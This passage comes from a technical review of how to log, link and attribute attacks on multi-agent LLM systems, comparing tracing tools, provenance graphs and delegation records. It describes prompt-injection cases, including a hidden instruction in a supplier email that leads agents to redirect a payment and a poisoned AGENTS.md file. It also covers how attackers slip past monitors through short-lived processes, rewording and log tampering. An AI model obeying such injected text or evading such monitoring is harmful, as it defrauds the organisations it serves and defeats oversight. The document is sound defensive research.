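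The benchmark's design also favors the program. Each simulated attacker had its own preferred tools and writing style, so the data contained the signals the program uses. Real attackers may be less consistent. On sessions from two real agent frameworks, run in a closed test environment with scripted attacks, the program had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.71.

Disguising the attacks lowered the AUROC surprisingly little. It fell from 0.816 to 0.807 when attackers changed their wording, timing and order of tool calls together. In another test, where attackers knew which features the program compared, it fell from 0.852 to 0.833. But in earlier unpublished runs, stronger rewording and decoy tool calls had lowered it to 0.68. Park and colleagues reported the test with milder disguises because others could reproduce it. They did not test attackers who can see their scores and adjust.

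### Half a million pairs

A thousand sessions make 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. If five of the sessions belong to one campaign, only 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 of those pairs are true links. With an AUROC of 0.82, 18% of the false pairs, or about 89,900, score higher than a true link on average. An analyst working down a list of pairs ranked by score would be unlikely to reach the campaign.

Narrowing the search helps a lot. The table assumes that a first detector flags 40 of the thousand sessions, including all five from the campaign, and that the AUROC stays at 0.82.

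| Search | Pairs | True links | False pairs above an average true link |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 sessions | 499,500 | 10 | About 89,900 |
| The 40 flagged sessions | 780 | 10 | About 139 |
| One confirmed attack against the other 39 | 39 | 4 | About 6 |

The last search is practical because an analyst who has one confirmed attack could read the ten or fifteen most similar cases and expect to find some of the others. However, the first detector must keep the minor incidents that make up a campaign. If it flags each of the five sessions independently with a probability of one half, only 2.5 of the ten true links between pairs of sessions remain on average.

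The benchmark results confirm that the unfiltered search is hard. The 2,000 sessions form 1,999,000 pairs, of which 1,728 are true links. Only 2 of the program's 20 highest-scoring pairs were true links, and only 5 of its top 100. That is still far better than chance, since 100 randomly selected pairs would usually contain none. The AUROC of 0.82 does not reflect this difficulty because Park and colleagues calculated it without the harmless sessions.

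Harmless sessions also make it harder for the program to group sessions by campaign. Park and colleagues evaluated the groups with the *V-measure*, which is 1 if every group matches one campaign exactly and 0 if the groups are unrelated to campaigns. The V-measure was 0.44 for campaign sessions alone and 0.27 for all sessions. People who do similar work every day also leave consistent patterns, so the program grouped their sessions together. A company that blocked every group would block some of its own teams. Park and colleagues recommend using the score only to choose which cases an analyst should read together.

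### Sharing fingerprints without sharing prompts

One gateway covers one organization at most. Even within a company, privacy rules may prevent one service from showing its users' prompts to another. Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025), in *BinaryShield*, describe a system from Microsoft that lets a service warn others about an attack without revealing the text. When a service flags a suspicious prompt, the system makes a fingerprint in four steps:

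1. It replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders.
2. It turns the text into an embedding of 768 numbers.
3. It keeps only the sign of each number, which leaves 768 bits.
4. It flips each bit at random with probability 1 / (e^α + 1), where a lower α gives more privacy.

The other services fingerprint their own past prompts in the same way, count the fingerprints that differ from the new one in few enough bits, and report only that count. With α = 2, the last step flips about 12% of the bits, or 92 of 768. Two fingerprints of the same prompt then differ in about 161 bits, while two random fingerprints differ in about 384. This gap is wide enough for the services to recognize a repeated attack despite the noise.

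The system also recognized reworded attacks. In a test with equal numbers of paraphrased attacks and unrelated harmless pairs, its F1 score was 0.94, compared with 0.77 for SimHash, an older fingerprinting method. In a more realistic test, Gill and colleagues hid attacks among 100,000 prompts, most of them from ordinary conversations. The correct match came first in 79% of searches and in the top five in 93%. Without the privacy steps, it came first in 85%. Stronger privacy reduced accuracy much more. With α = 1 and 50,000 prompts, the correct match came first in only 44% of searches.

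The random flips only partly protect privacy. They limit what each bit reveals, but someone with the whole fingerprint can still test a guess at the prompt. A correct guess would differ from the fingerprint in about 92 bits, and a random one in about 384. This matters most when a filter has flagged a harmless prompt by mistake, because the fingerprint then describes a private conversation. Gill and colleagues did not test whether anyone could reconstruct a prompt from its fingerprint.

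A match also differs from a link in Park and colleagues' task, because it shows only that two services received similar text, and two strangers may have copied the same attack from a website. Services start sharing only after one of them has flagged the attack, so fragments that look harmless to every service would never produce a fingerprint.

### Who would run an exchange?

BinaryShield connects services within one company. Separate companies would first have to agree on an embedding model and settings, because fingerprints from different models are not comparable. They would also need a trusted organization to pass the fingerprints on.

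The closest existing arrangement is a March 2025 agreement among six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have already exchanged collections of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The forum plans to try sharing with other AI developers. Most companies that only use agents do not take part, although their agents receive many of the attacks.

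A public exchange in the United States has been slow to appear. In July 2025, the government proposed a center for sharing information about AI threats, but Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported the following February that the plan was still an internal memo with no launch date. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the centers that industries already have. The White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in July 2026, but *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes its job as coordinating the repair of software flaws, not matching attacks.

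Legal risk also discourages sharing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that companies will share less if doing so could expose them to penalties, lawsuits or a duty to report an incident. A 2015 US law protects companies that exchange data on threats, but its protections expire on December 11, 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035.

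### Identifying people by how they write

A system that can link an attacker's prompts can also link those of other users. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) studied 20,680 real prompts from 1,034 people and found that even short, practical requests contain habits of wording that help identify who wrote them. But the same person's style varied between contexts, which makes missed links and false links more likely.

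The content of a prompt can reveal even more than its style. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent descriptions of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with names and direct links removed. The agent searched the web and correctly identified 226 of them, but named the wrong person in 25 cases. These users had once linked their forum accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues also note that matches become less reliable when there are more candidates, or when the person may not be among them. A company searching for an unknown attacker usually faces both problems.

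Park and colleagues advise companies to limit who can see the fingerprints, delete those of harmless sessions first, and avoid matching across organizations without explicit rules. A company could also discard the prompts and compare only tool use. This lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.78 on the benchmark, and from 0.66 to 0.56 and from 0.70 to 0.58 on the two real frameworks, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

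## What should be recorded, and at which layer?

The gateway in Park and colleagues' task records prompts and tool calls, but not what those calls do on the computers where the agents run. A company that designs its own records can choose what to collect. *Application traces* come from the software that runs the agents and contain prompts, replies and the tool calls that agents declare. *System records* come from the operating system and show which processes start, which files they open and which connections they make. *Cross-layer* tools collect both and try to join them. The choice matters most when an attack takes effect long after the agent behind it has finished.

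### Application traces

An application trace is the easiest record for a person to follow because it uses the same units as the task, such as an agent, a question to a model or a tool call. OpenTelemetry is trying to standardize the names of these units so that records from different products can be combined. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, the model and the number of tokens. Only the operation type and the model provider are required for every call to an agent.

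Recording the text of prompts and tool arguments is optional. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, it is off by default because the text can contain sensitive data. In the purchasing system, a trace with default settings would record that the email agent called its model on Monday morning, but not the email or the account number. The version of the conventions published on OpenTelemetry's main site also had no standard operation for reading or writing shared memory, so the trace might have no record of the note that carried the attack.

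OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and that on August 21 they still had the status "Development" and no official release. Adapting each new agent framework to the conventions also takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). The project is testing a team of AI agents that does much of this work while engineers review its plans and code.

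*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) reviews 90 studies and compares 16 approaches to logging. The approaches commonly record each operation's inputs and outputs, but they are less consistent in recording how agents are connected, why an agent acted and what permissions it had. A common format does not fill these gaps, and two frameworks may use the same field for different things.

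An application trace also contains only what the software reports. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentSight* that a single shell command can take an agent's activity out of the trace. If a tool starts another program and that program contacts a server, the trace may contain only a successful tool call.

### System records

Monitors such as Falco and Tracee record *system calls*, the requests that a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. An agent's program has to make a system call to open a file, whatever its framework reports. But records of system calls don't show why an action was taken. As Zheng and colleagues note, an agent writing a script to analyze data looks the same at this layer as a compromised agent writing a malicious script.

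System records may not distinguish one agent from another. In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) tested their monitoring tool on agents built with the AutoGen framework, and it linked three agents to a single process. If that process opens a file, the operating system has no record of which agent needed it. The records also cover only the local machine, so a call to a remote tool appears just as a network connection.

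### A file that acts an hour later

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a delayed attack to compare the layers. An attacker gets an agent to write a harmful script and add it to the computer's list of hourly jobs, and the agent then exits. An hour later the scheduler, an ordinary part of the operating system, runs the script, which connects to the attacker's computer. Only the files that the agent left behind link the scheduler to the agent.

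The table includes two cross-layer tools, Zheng and colleagues' AgentSight and Bao and colleagues' AgentLoupe. It also separates ordinary system monitors from *system provenance* tools, which follow data from one process or file to the next.

| Record | What it contains | Where it breaks off |
|---|---|---|
| Application trace | The request, the reply and, if the framework reports it, the tool call that wrote the script | When the agent exits. The script's run and its connection are missing |
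| Ordinary system monitor | The new files, the script's run and the connection | Between these events, which appear as separate entries |
| System provenance | A chain from the connection back to the agent's process | At that process. The whole session is one item, so the request behind the script is missing |
| AgentSight | The request, joined to the agent's own actions | When the scheduler starts the script, because the scheduler is not part of the agent's family of processes |
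| AgentLoupe | The request, the files, the script's run and the connection | It did not break off in this test |

Bao and colleagues seem to have inferred the other tools' results from the tools' designs, since they list a direct comparison on such attacks as future work. The inference is sound for AgentSight, whose rules exclude this case.

### Matching by family, time and text

AgentSight needs no changes to the agents. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. One of these programs copies the agent's messages to its model just before encryption, and the replies just after decryption. Another records system calls. AgentSight then uses three clues to decide which reply led to which action:

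- *Family*: the action comes from the agent's process or from a process descended from it.
- *Time*: the action follows the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- *Text*: a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the system call.

Suppose a reply proposes running a file called build.sh, and 200 milliseconds later a process that the agent started opens build.sh. The file name, the timing and the process all point to that reply as the cause. These clues are weaker when agents work at the same time. If two agents share a process and receive replies mentioning build.sh within the same half second, the clues cannot show which reply led to the file being opened.

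Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on one prompt injection. They asked a coding agent to build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent then sent a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight merged 521 events into 37, and a second language model used these to flag the agent's actions as not fitting its task. In another test, a team of six coding agents left 3,153 events even after merging, too many for a person to read comfortably.

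AgentSight slowed three coding tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%, or 2.9% on average. Zheng and colleagues report only case studies, so AgentSight's detection and false-alarm rates are unknown.

### Labels that travel with files

AgentLoupe also uses eBPF, but it does not have to guess the links afterward. When an agent sends its model a new, independent prompt, AgentLoupe labels that exchange with a number, then passes the label on according to fixed rules.

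| Event | Effect on the label |
|---|---|
| A labeled process starts another process | The new process inherits the label |
| A labeled process writes to a file | The file receives the label |
| A process opens or runs a labeled file | The process receives the label |
| A labeled process connects to a network or sends data | The connection receives the label |
| A process receives data over a labeled connection | The process receives the label |

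Suppose the exchange in the delayed attack is numbered 7. The agent writes the script and the schedule entry, so both files receive label 7. The files keep the label, so the scheduler still receives it when it opens the entry an hour later. The process it starts inherits the label, and so does the connection to the attacker. An investigator who searches for label 7 finds the original request and everything that followed.

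In a second test, one session wrote a harmful instruction into AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read for guidance. A later session read the file and carried out the instruction when a user made an ordinary request. The later session had its own prompt and therefore its own number, but AgentLoupe linked that number to the earlier one, so the record separates the two requests while preserving the influence of one on the other.

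Bao and colleagues measured the slowdown on three tasks with Claude Code, averaging five runs of each.

| Task | Time without monitoring | AgentSight | AgentLoupe, labels not passed on | Full AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 167.1 s | +4.5% | +1.7% | +4.5% |
| Writing code | 100.4 s | +2.5% | +3.1% | +8.0% |
| Compiling code | 23.0 s | +1.7% | −0.1% | +7.7% |

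Passing on the labels accounts for more than half of AgentLoupe's slowdown in every task. Small differences in the table, such as compilation running 0.1% faster with monitoring, mean little because runs also vary in how often the agent calls its model.

The two staged cases are the only evidence that AgentLoupe traces attacks correctly. Bao and colleagues did not measure how often it misses a link or adds a false one, and they acknowledge that labels may spread too widely. This is likely to happen at the scheduler. Once the scheduler has received label 7, any process it starts could inherit the label under the rules above, including the company's nightly backup. If the backup then reads and writes thousands of files, label 7 would be of little use for identifying what the attacker touched. Users can make labels expire, but with an expiry time of 30 minutes, AgentLoupe would lose track of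 the delayed attack.

File labels can also be too coarse. If the purchasing company keeps the details of its several hundred suppliers in one database file, a change to one supplier labels the whole file. The payment agent's later read would then be linked to the file, but the label wouldn't show which supplier's details came from the email. To identify the supplier, the database itself has to keep a history of each record.

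### Leaving a doubtful link out

A wrong link between application and system records can be worse than a missing one, because it may attribute one agent's action to another. To reduce this risk, Wong and Chen's ExecWeave keeps the two kinds of record separate and links them only under strict conditions. When an agent declares a command, ExecWeave looks for matching processes over the next three seconds. It stops sooner if the tool call ends or the agent declares another command. If exactly one process matches, ExecWeave adds a link and marks it as inferred, but if two or more match, it adds none.

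This rule fails when the real process is missing from the records and another process happens to match. Such gaps are likely with ExecWeave's basic version, which checks the list of running processes at fixed intervals. This method works on Windows, macOS and Linux but can miss a process that starts and ends between two checks. Wong and Chen measured how often this happens, running 30 trials for each combination.

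| Typical lifetime of the process | Time between checks | Trials in which ExecWeave recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 |

The results are close to what simple arithmetic predicts. If a process lasts L milliseconds and a monitor checks every T milliseconds, the monitor sees the process with probability L/T, or with certainty if L is at least T. With L = 263 and T = 500, this gives 53%, compared with 43% in the test. An attacker's program that finishes in a few milliseconds would usually escape a monitor that checks twice a second. Tools that record system calls as they happen do not miss processes for being short.

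Constant checking also takes time, and ExecWeave slowed three jobs by 62%, 85% and 409%. The job slowed by 409% normally takes a tenth of a second, so much of the added time may come from starting the monitor. These figures can't fairly be compared with AgentLoupe's 4.5% to 8.0%, because Wong and Chen's three jobs only worked with files and processes, while agents spend much of their time waiting for a model.

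### A graph from email to payment

A *provenance graph* records which data, agents and actions each result came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, divides the graph's nodes into pieces of content, such as an email or a tool's output, and actions, such as a tool call. An edge records how two nodes are related, for example that an action used or produced some content.

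In the purchasing example, the main path has five pieces of content and four actions (in italics):

Supplier's email → *email agent summarizes it* → note in shared memory → *coordinator assigns the update* → task message → *database agent changes the record* → supplier record, version 2 → *payment agent pays the invoice* → payment of €18,400

The genuine invoice also leads into the payment agent's action, so the full graph branches at that point. Building the path requires one small piece of information at each step.

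| Part of the path | What the system must record |
|---|---|
| Email to note | Which email the agent read, and which note it then wrote |
| Note to task | Which note the coordinator read from memory |
| Task to supplier record | Which message led to the new version of the record |
| Supplier record to payment | Which version of the record the payment agent read |

The last row links Monday's events to Wednesday's. The two days are recorded in separate traces, but both traces refer to version 2 of the same supplier record, so an investigator can get from the payment to the email in a few steps without searching thousands of notes.

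Some links in such a graph are more reliable than others. Wang and colleagues distinguish links that the software records directly, links that a person or model infers later, and links that an agent reports about itself. The software can record that the email agent read the email and then wrote the note. A person or model has to infer that the account number came from the email, though the inference is strong if the same digits appear in both the email and the note. It is harder to establish whether the database agent would have made the change without the note, and doing so may require running the system again. An agent's explanation is the weakest evidence, because a model may act on a note that it never mentions.

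ExecWeave applies this idea by grading each link on the evidence for it. A link that rests on a recorded system call can receive an A, while an inferred link receives a D. A finding that depends on several links receives the lowest of their grades, so a single inferred link can lower the grade of the whole finding.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, propose a larger graph that also covers the models, prompts, tools and long-term memory available to each agent. Its nodes include security details, such as where a text came from and whether a user confirmed an action. They compare kinds of record by how well each shows six things: where a risk entered, how it developed, whether it persisted, whether it reached other agents, why it led to an action and what harm it did. By their assessment, ordinary logs partly show entry, persistence and harm, but not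 the other three. Traces and general provenance graphs partly show all six.

Li and colleagues give full marks only to their own design, which they built to answer these questions. They tested it by staging four attacks in the agent framework OpenClaw. In one, a tampered message changed the role of one agent, which passed the mistake on to another. The graph connected the stages of each attack, but they report no false-alarm rate. The graph also has nodes for each agent's reasoning, and the content of those nodes may be no more reliable than any other account an agent gives of itself.

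### Volume and sampling

Snowflake, a data company that sells storage for agent traces, reports that they contain more and larger spans than ordinary traces, and that teams often drop some of the data to save money.

One cause of the volume is repetition. OpenTelemetry's optional field for prompts holds the whole chat history that the model receives, and an agent sends a longer history with every call. If an agent makes n calls and each adds m tokens to the history, the trace stores

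m + 2m + … + nm = mn(n + 1)/2

tokens. With 30 calls and 1,000 new tokens per call, that is 465,000 tokens, although the history contains only 30,000. A system can avoid most of this by storing each message once and referring to it by its *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the text. ExecWeave can store content in this way.

System records add to the total. In one of Wong and Chen's tests, 6.7 seconds of file-heavy work produced about 12 megabytes of records. Nonstop work at that rate would produce more than 150 gigabytes a day, though most agents would produce far less because they spend much of their time waiting.

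Keeping a random sample of traces saves space but can break the links between them. Suppose the purchasing company keeps 10% of its traces. The attack runs through two, Monday's and Wednesday's, so the chance of keeping both is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If an attack runs through k traces and the company keeps each one independently with probability s, the chance of keeping them all is sᵏ.

Choosing more carefully which spans to keep may not help either. The fields OpenTelemetry recommends for making this choice early are the operation type, model, provider, and server address and port. These would be the same in an attacked run and a harmless one. A company could instead decide after each run and keep those with errors or long delays, but the purchasing attack caused neither.

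It makes more sense to sample the text and keep every link. Suppose the company has 1,000 runs a day with 64 spans each, and each span contains 20 kilobytes of text and half a kilobyte of identifiers. The text takes up about 1.3 gigabytes a day and the identifiers only 32 megabytes, so the company could keep a year of identifiers in less than 12 gigabytes.

### Private data in the records

Companies are often reluctant to store the text that investigators most want, because prompts and tool results can contain customers' messages, source code and passwords. OpenTelemetry's default protects this data but also omits the supplier's email, where the purchasing attack began. AgentSight and AgentLoupe avoid that gap by reading all the decrypted traffic between an agent and its model, so their records are a more attractive target for thieves.

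A company can reduce the conflict by storing hashes in place of sensitive values. If the email and the payment contain the same account number, their hashes match, and an investigator can connect the two without seeing the number. The company needs to compute the hashes with a secret key and store the key elsewhere. Otherwise, someone who stole the records could hash every possible account number at a bank and look for a match.

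Deleting text after a fixed period also limits the damage from a theft. But if the company deletes emails after 30 days and discovers the attack on day 40, investigators can use the graph to trace the attack to an email but can no longer read it. The company should keep emails that led to a change in bank details longer than the rest.

### Records that an attacker can alter

Application traces are the most exposed to tampering, because the software that writes them usually runs alongside the agent. An agent that obeys an attacker's commands might be able to switch the recording off or edit the file. An attacker with administrator rights can also remove a monitor at the edge of the operating system, although Zheng and colleagues describe recording there as tamper-proof. The script in Bao and colleagues' delayed attack apparently ran with such rights, since they describe it as an entry in the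 administrator's schedule.

Few designs protect stored records from tampering. Li and colleagues assume that attackers cannot tamper with them. Wang and colleagues compared published descriptions of monitoring and provenance systems and found no mention of protection against later changes. ExecWeave keeps a list of fingerprints that can expose a changed file, but Wong and Chen warn that this is no defense if an attacker can change both the file and the list.

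A standard remedy is a *hash chain*, in which the fingerprint of each record also depends on the one before it:

fᵢ = hash(fᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

If someone alters record 50, fingerprint 50 and every later one no longer match. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a system the agents cannot reach. The chain then reveals changes to anything recorded before the last copy, but not records that were false from the start or events the software never recorded.

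Attackers can also use the records to target whoever reads them. A full log of the purchasing attack contains the email's hidden instruction, and AgentSight and AgentLoupe both use a language model to analyze their traces. Neither paper tests whether text in a trace can mislead that model. A company can reduce this risk by building the graph from software-assigned identifiers, marking outside text as untrusted, and giving the model that reads it no tools.

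### A minimum set of fields

The evidence supports recording the following for every run, even if the company keeps the full text of only some.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Time, run, agent, agent version and the step that led to this one | Without shared identifiers, staff have to join the agents' separate logs by hand |
| Identifier, sender and recipient of every message | These let a reader follow each handoff, as in Seyedghorban and colleagues' traces |
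| Every read and write of shared memory and important records, with the item's version | They connect events on different days, such as the email and the payment |
| Name, arguments, result and success of every tool call | Zavrak's graph-based detector did much better with the content of calls than without it |
| Source of every text that comes from outside | It distinguishes a stranger's account number from one that an employee entered |
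| Processes, files and connections, with the model exchange behind them | In the delayed attack, an application trace ends before the harm begins |
| Whether software recorded a link or someone inferred it | It keeps a guess from turning into an accusation |

CASPIAN also detected more attacks with records of memory, tools and execution than with messages alone. When fields such as tool arguments could contain private data, a company can store keyed hashes of them and keep the original text separately for a shorter time.

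Different studies support each row, and none tested the whole set or removed one field at a time to see which an investigation could do without. A company with limited resources could start with memory and record versions. They take up little space, OpenTelemetry's published conventions had no standard operation for memory, and in the purchasing example they are the only link between the two days. The list still lacks the permission behind each action, which needs a different kind of record.

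## Can the records show under whose authority an action was taken?

The records described so far can connect an action to its cause, but not to the person who authorized it. Suppose staff at the purchasing company have given its agents three standing jobs. A purchasing clerk has asked them to update delivery dates from suppliers' emails, a finance manager to update suppliers' bank details once an employee has confirmed the change by phone, and an accounts manager to pay approved invoices every Wednesday. Each job is a *delegation*, which is authority that a person or service gives an agent and that the agent may pass on to other agents.

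On Monday, the database agent changed a supplier's bank account. If it was working on the clerk's job, the change went beyond what the clerk had asked for. If it was working on the finance manager's job, a change like this was expected, and the question is whether anyone made the phone call. The company's logs are consistent with both cases because no entry identifies the job the agent was working on.

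### Authority, cause and time

An investigator who finds one harmful action usually wants to see everything else the agents did under the same delegation, since those actions used the same permissions. Most logs make it easier to group actions by trace or time, but those groups may not match the delegations.

A trace does not reliably identify the delegation behind an action. One delegation can start many traces; the clerk's job, for example, starts a new trace whenever an email arrives. A single trace can also contain several delegations. If three managers have each authorized payments from their own budgets, Wednesday's payment run acts for all three in one trace. Timing is also unreliable, because two jobs may run in the same minute and one job may pause for days.

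Grouping records by delegation can also miss part of an attack. The agents paid the attacker under the accounts manager's delegation, so a search for the clerk's job would find the email and the altered record but not the payment. Connecting the email to the payment requires a provenance graph, which traces causes. An investigator therefore needs both delegation links and causal links, and needs to keep them separate.

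Some designs use the same links to record both cause and authority. The audit record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses the parent span, the step that called the current one, to represent chains of delegation. This works only when each step gets its authority from the step that called it. The accounts manager set up the payment job weeks before Wednesday's run. That run starts a new trace, so no parent span links it to the manager's decision. The record also lists *scopes*, the kinds of action an agent has permission to take, but two jobs with the same scopes would look identical.

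### One set of logs, several answers

Mishra and Sharad (2026) show that ordinary logs contain little information about delegation. In their example, one agent takes five actions for one user within a short time, and each action has its own trace.

| Action | Tool | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Read document D1 | Docs | 1 |
| Search the sales channel | Slack | 2 |
| Read document D2 | Docs | 3 |
| Post a draft summary to the sales channel | Slack | 4 |
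| Write a report | Docs | 5 |

Grouping the five logged actions by time gives one delegation, grouping them by tool gives two (one in Docs and one in Slack), and grouping them by trace gives five. If each action belongs to exactly one delegation, there are 52 ways to divide the five actions, and all of them are consistent with the logs.

Whether the user gave the agent one job or two matters if D2 is confidential. If the user asked for a single summary based on everything, the post to the sales channel may contain material from D2 and was made under the same grant of authority. If the user gave the agent two separate jobs, the investigator has to ask why an agent working on one would have used a document from the other.

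Mishra and Sharad prove the general result by considering any log with at least two actions, including all its timestamps, details and causal links. If there are two delegations, the actions can be divided between them in more than one way. The log is the same for every division, because nothing in it depends on which actions belong to which delegation. No method of analysis can therefore recover the true division from the log alone.

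The proof's key assumption is that no record contains the delegation or anything equivalent to it. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption, so the proof is less informative than it may seem. Real logs often contain partial clues. If the clerk's delegation gives no access to bank details, and the software enforces that limit, an investigator can rule out the clerk's job as the authority for Monday's change. Access rules like this may leave only a few possible divisions, whereas the proof treats every division as possible.

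### What current records leave out

Several sources suggest that records often don't show under whose authority an action was taken. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that runtime records capture the agent that carried out an action but not the chain of delegation above it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how that chain is lost. A person's request may pass through a coordinator, a sub-agent and a retrieval agent before a piece of connecting software writes to a database. Each of them can have a valid identity even though no record links the write to the person's request.

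Many systems do not distinguish an agent from the person using it. If an employee lets an agent log in with the employee's own password, the agent's actions appear in every log as the employee's. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, compares this to giving another person your password. Its members report that private equity firms have deployed assistants this way for documents and email. If a prompt injection occurred at such a firm, an investigator could not tell from the logs whether the employee or the agent had acted.

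### Why a session number is not enough

If a company numbers each session and treats everything in it as one job, its records may not show which actions belong together. The clerk's job runs every working day, so a month of it could produce about twenty sessions with nothing to connect them. If the coordinator creates another agent for a subtask, that agent may start its own session, and retries can split the job further. A session can also contain more than one job, such as when a user asks for a summary and then authorizes a payment in the same conversation.

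Adding a "delegation" field for the agents to fill in would not be enough either, because a compromised agent could enter the number of a harmless job. The company would also need a rule for what happens to the number when one agent hands part of its work to another.

### A gateway that records delegations

Mishra and Sharad instead put a gateway between the agents and their tools. It has four tasks:

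- It gives each delegation a number, tied to a person or service whose identity it has verified, and attaches that number to every tool call made under the delegation.
- When an agent passes authority to another agent, the gateway records which delegation the new one came from, called its *parent*.
- It translates the operations of different tools into a common vocabulary. For example, "get", "download" and "readFile" all become "read".
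- If it cannot determine the delegation behind a call, it marks the delegation as unknown instead of guessing.

Every record must contain the time, an event number, the delegation, the person, the agent, the tool and the action. The gateway does not need the text of prompts or tool results, which avoids some of the privacy problems of full traces. The parent field is optional, but without it a search for one delegation would miss the work of agents that other agents created.

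The next table applies this to the purchasing attack, assuming that shared memory also sits behind the gateway. The clerk's job is delegation 1, and the accounts manager's is delegation 4.

| When | Action | Delegation | Parent | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:12 | Email agent reads a supplier's email | 2 | 1 | Purchasing clerk |
| Monday, 9:12 | Email agent writes a note to shared memory | 2 | 1 | Purchasing clerk |
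| Monday, 9:14 | Database agent writes to a supplier's bank details | 3 | 1 | Purchasing clerk |
| Wednesday, 10:02 | Payment agent pays an invoice | 5 | 4 | Accounts manager |

A search for delegation 1 and everything descended from it returns Monday's three actions. The third, a change to bank details, stands out because a job about delivery dates gives no reason for it. How much it stands out depends on how narrowly the company defines its delegations. If the clerk had asked the agents to "look after our supplier records", the same entry would look normal.

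A monitor could also search the records for actions that go beyond the assigned task. In another of Mishra and Sharad's examples, a user asks an agent to summarize the quarter's sales. The agent reads the sales figures and searches customer accounts, then opens a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a large channel. A monitor could flag the first use of a new kind of data without new approval beforehand. Mishra and Sharad did not measure how many attacks this rule would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

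*SARC* (2026) proposes a similar record. It requires every entry to identify who requested the action, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out, the tool used, the authority behind the action and the rules the system checked. Listing the planner separately from the agent that acted would help in the purchasing case, where the coordinator assigned the change and the database agent made it.

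### The test

Mishra and Sharad simulated 3,000 runs each of three kinds of work. In the first, an agent reads from several tools in parallel and combines the results. In the second, agents create other agents and pass authority to them. In the third, an agent tries something, fails, backs up and tries again. Between 60% and 80% of the simulated actions had a trace identifier.

They compared the gateway with three methods of grouping ordinary logs: by trace, by time window (the best of 5 seconds, 30 seconds and 2 minutes), and by a combination of trace, session, time, user, agent and tool. *Ambiguity* is meant to count the groupings that remain possible. *Recall* is the share of a delegation's actions that a method places in the right group.

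| Work | Measure | Trace | Time window | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads | Ambiguity, median | 1 | 169 | 1,543 |
| | Recall, median | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| | Recall, 5th percentile | 3% | 79% | 100% |
| Several agents | Ambiguity, median | 1 | 10,856 | 107,718 |
| | Recall, median | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Recall, 5th percentile | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Repeated attempts | Ambiguity, median | 1 | 130 | 1,107 |
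| | Recall, median | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| | Recall, 5th percentile | 3% | 68% | 100% |

The figures above follow the paper's results table, which lists both the ambiguity of 10,856 and the recall of 79% under time windows. The paper's text instead attributes the ambiguity to grouping by trace and the recall to the combination. The table is more plausible about the ambiguity figure, because each delegation in the multi-agent work formed a single connected trace, which should make grouping by trace easy.

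A typical delegation was split into 35 causally separate pieces in the parallel reads and 55 in the repeated attempts. If the actions were divided evenly among 35 pieces, finding one piece would recover only about 3% of them, which helps explain the low recall for grouping by trace.

The other results are harder to interpret. Recall does not penalize a method for including actions that belong elsewhere, so a method that put every action in the company into one group would score 100%. The combination could therefore have perfect recall even if its groups were far too large to be useful. Low ambiguity does not prove accuracy either. Grouping by trace usually left one answer, but that answer missed most of the delegation. The ambiguity figures also cannot count every grouping that fits the logs, because even 20 actions can be divided in about 52 trillion ways, and the proof implies that the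 logs exclude none of them.

The simulation also tested the multi-agent case less severely than it could have. Mishra and Sharad argue that the record of authority is lost when agents created by other agents leave separate traces, but in their simulation the traces stayed connected. They acknowledge that this was a feature of the setup and cannot be relied on elsewhere.

### Storage and delay

In a smaller test with real tool calls, the extra fields increased the average record from 341 to 588 bytes. The gateway added 0.01 milliseconds to a typical call and no more than 0.29 milliseconds to 95% of calls. This delay would not noticeably slow an agent that waits several seconds for its model. The test produced about 70,000 records, and Mishra and Sharad expect higher overhead at full scale.

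The storage adds up for a very large operator. The simulation's settings go up to 2 million delegations a day. With 100 actions in each, the extra fields take up

2,000,000 × 100 × 247 bytes ≈ 49 gigabytes a day

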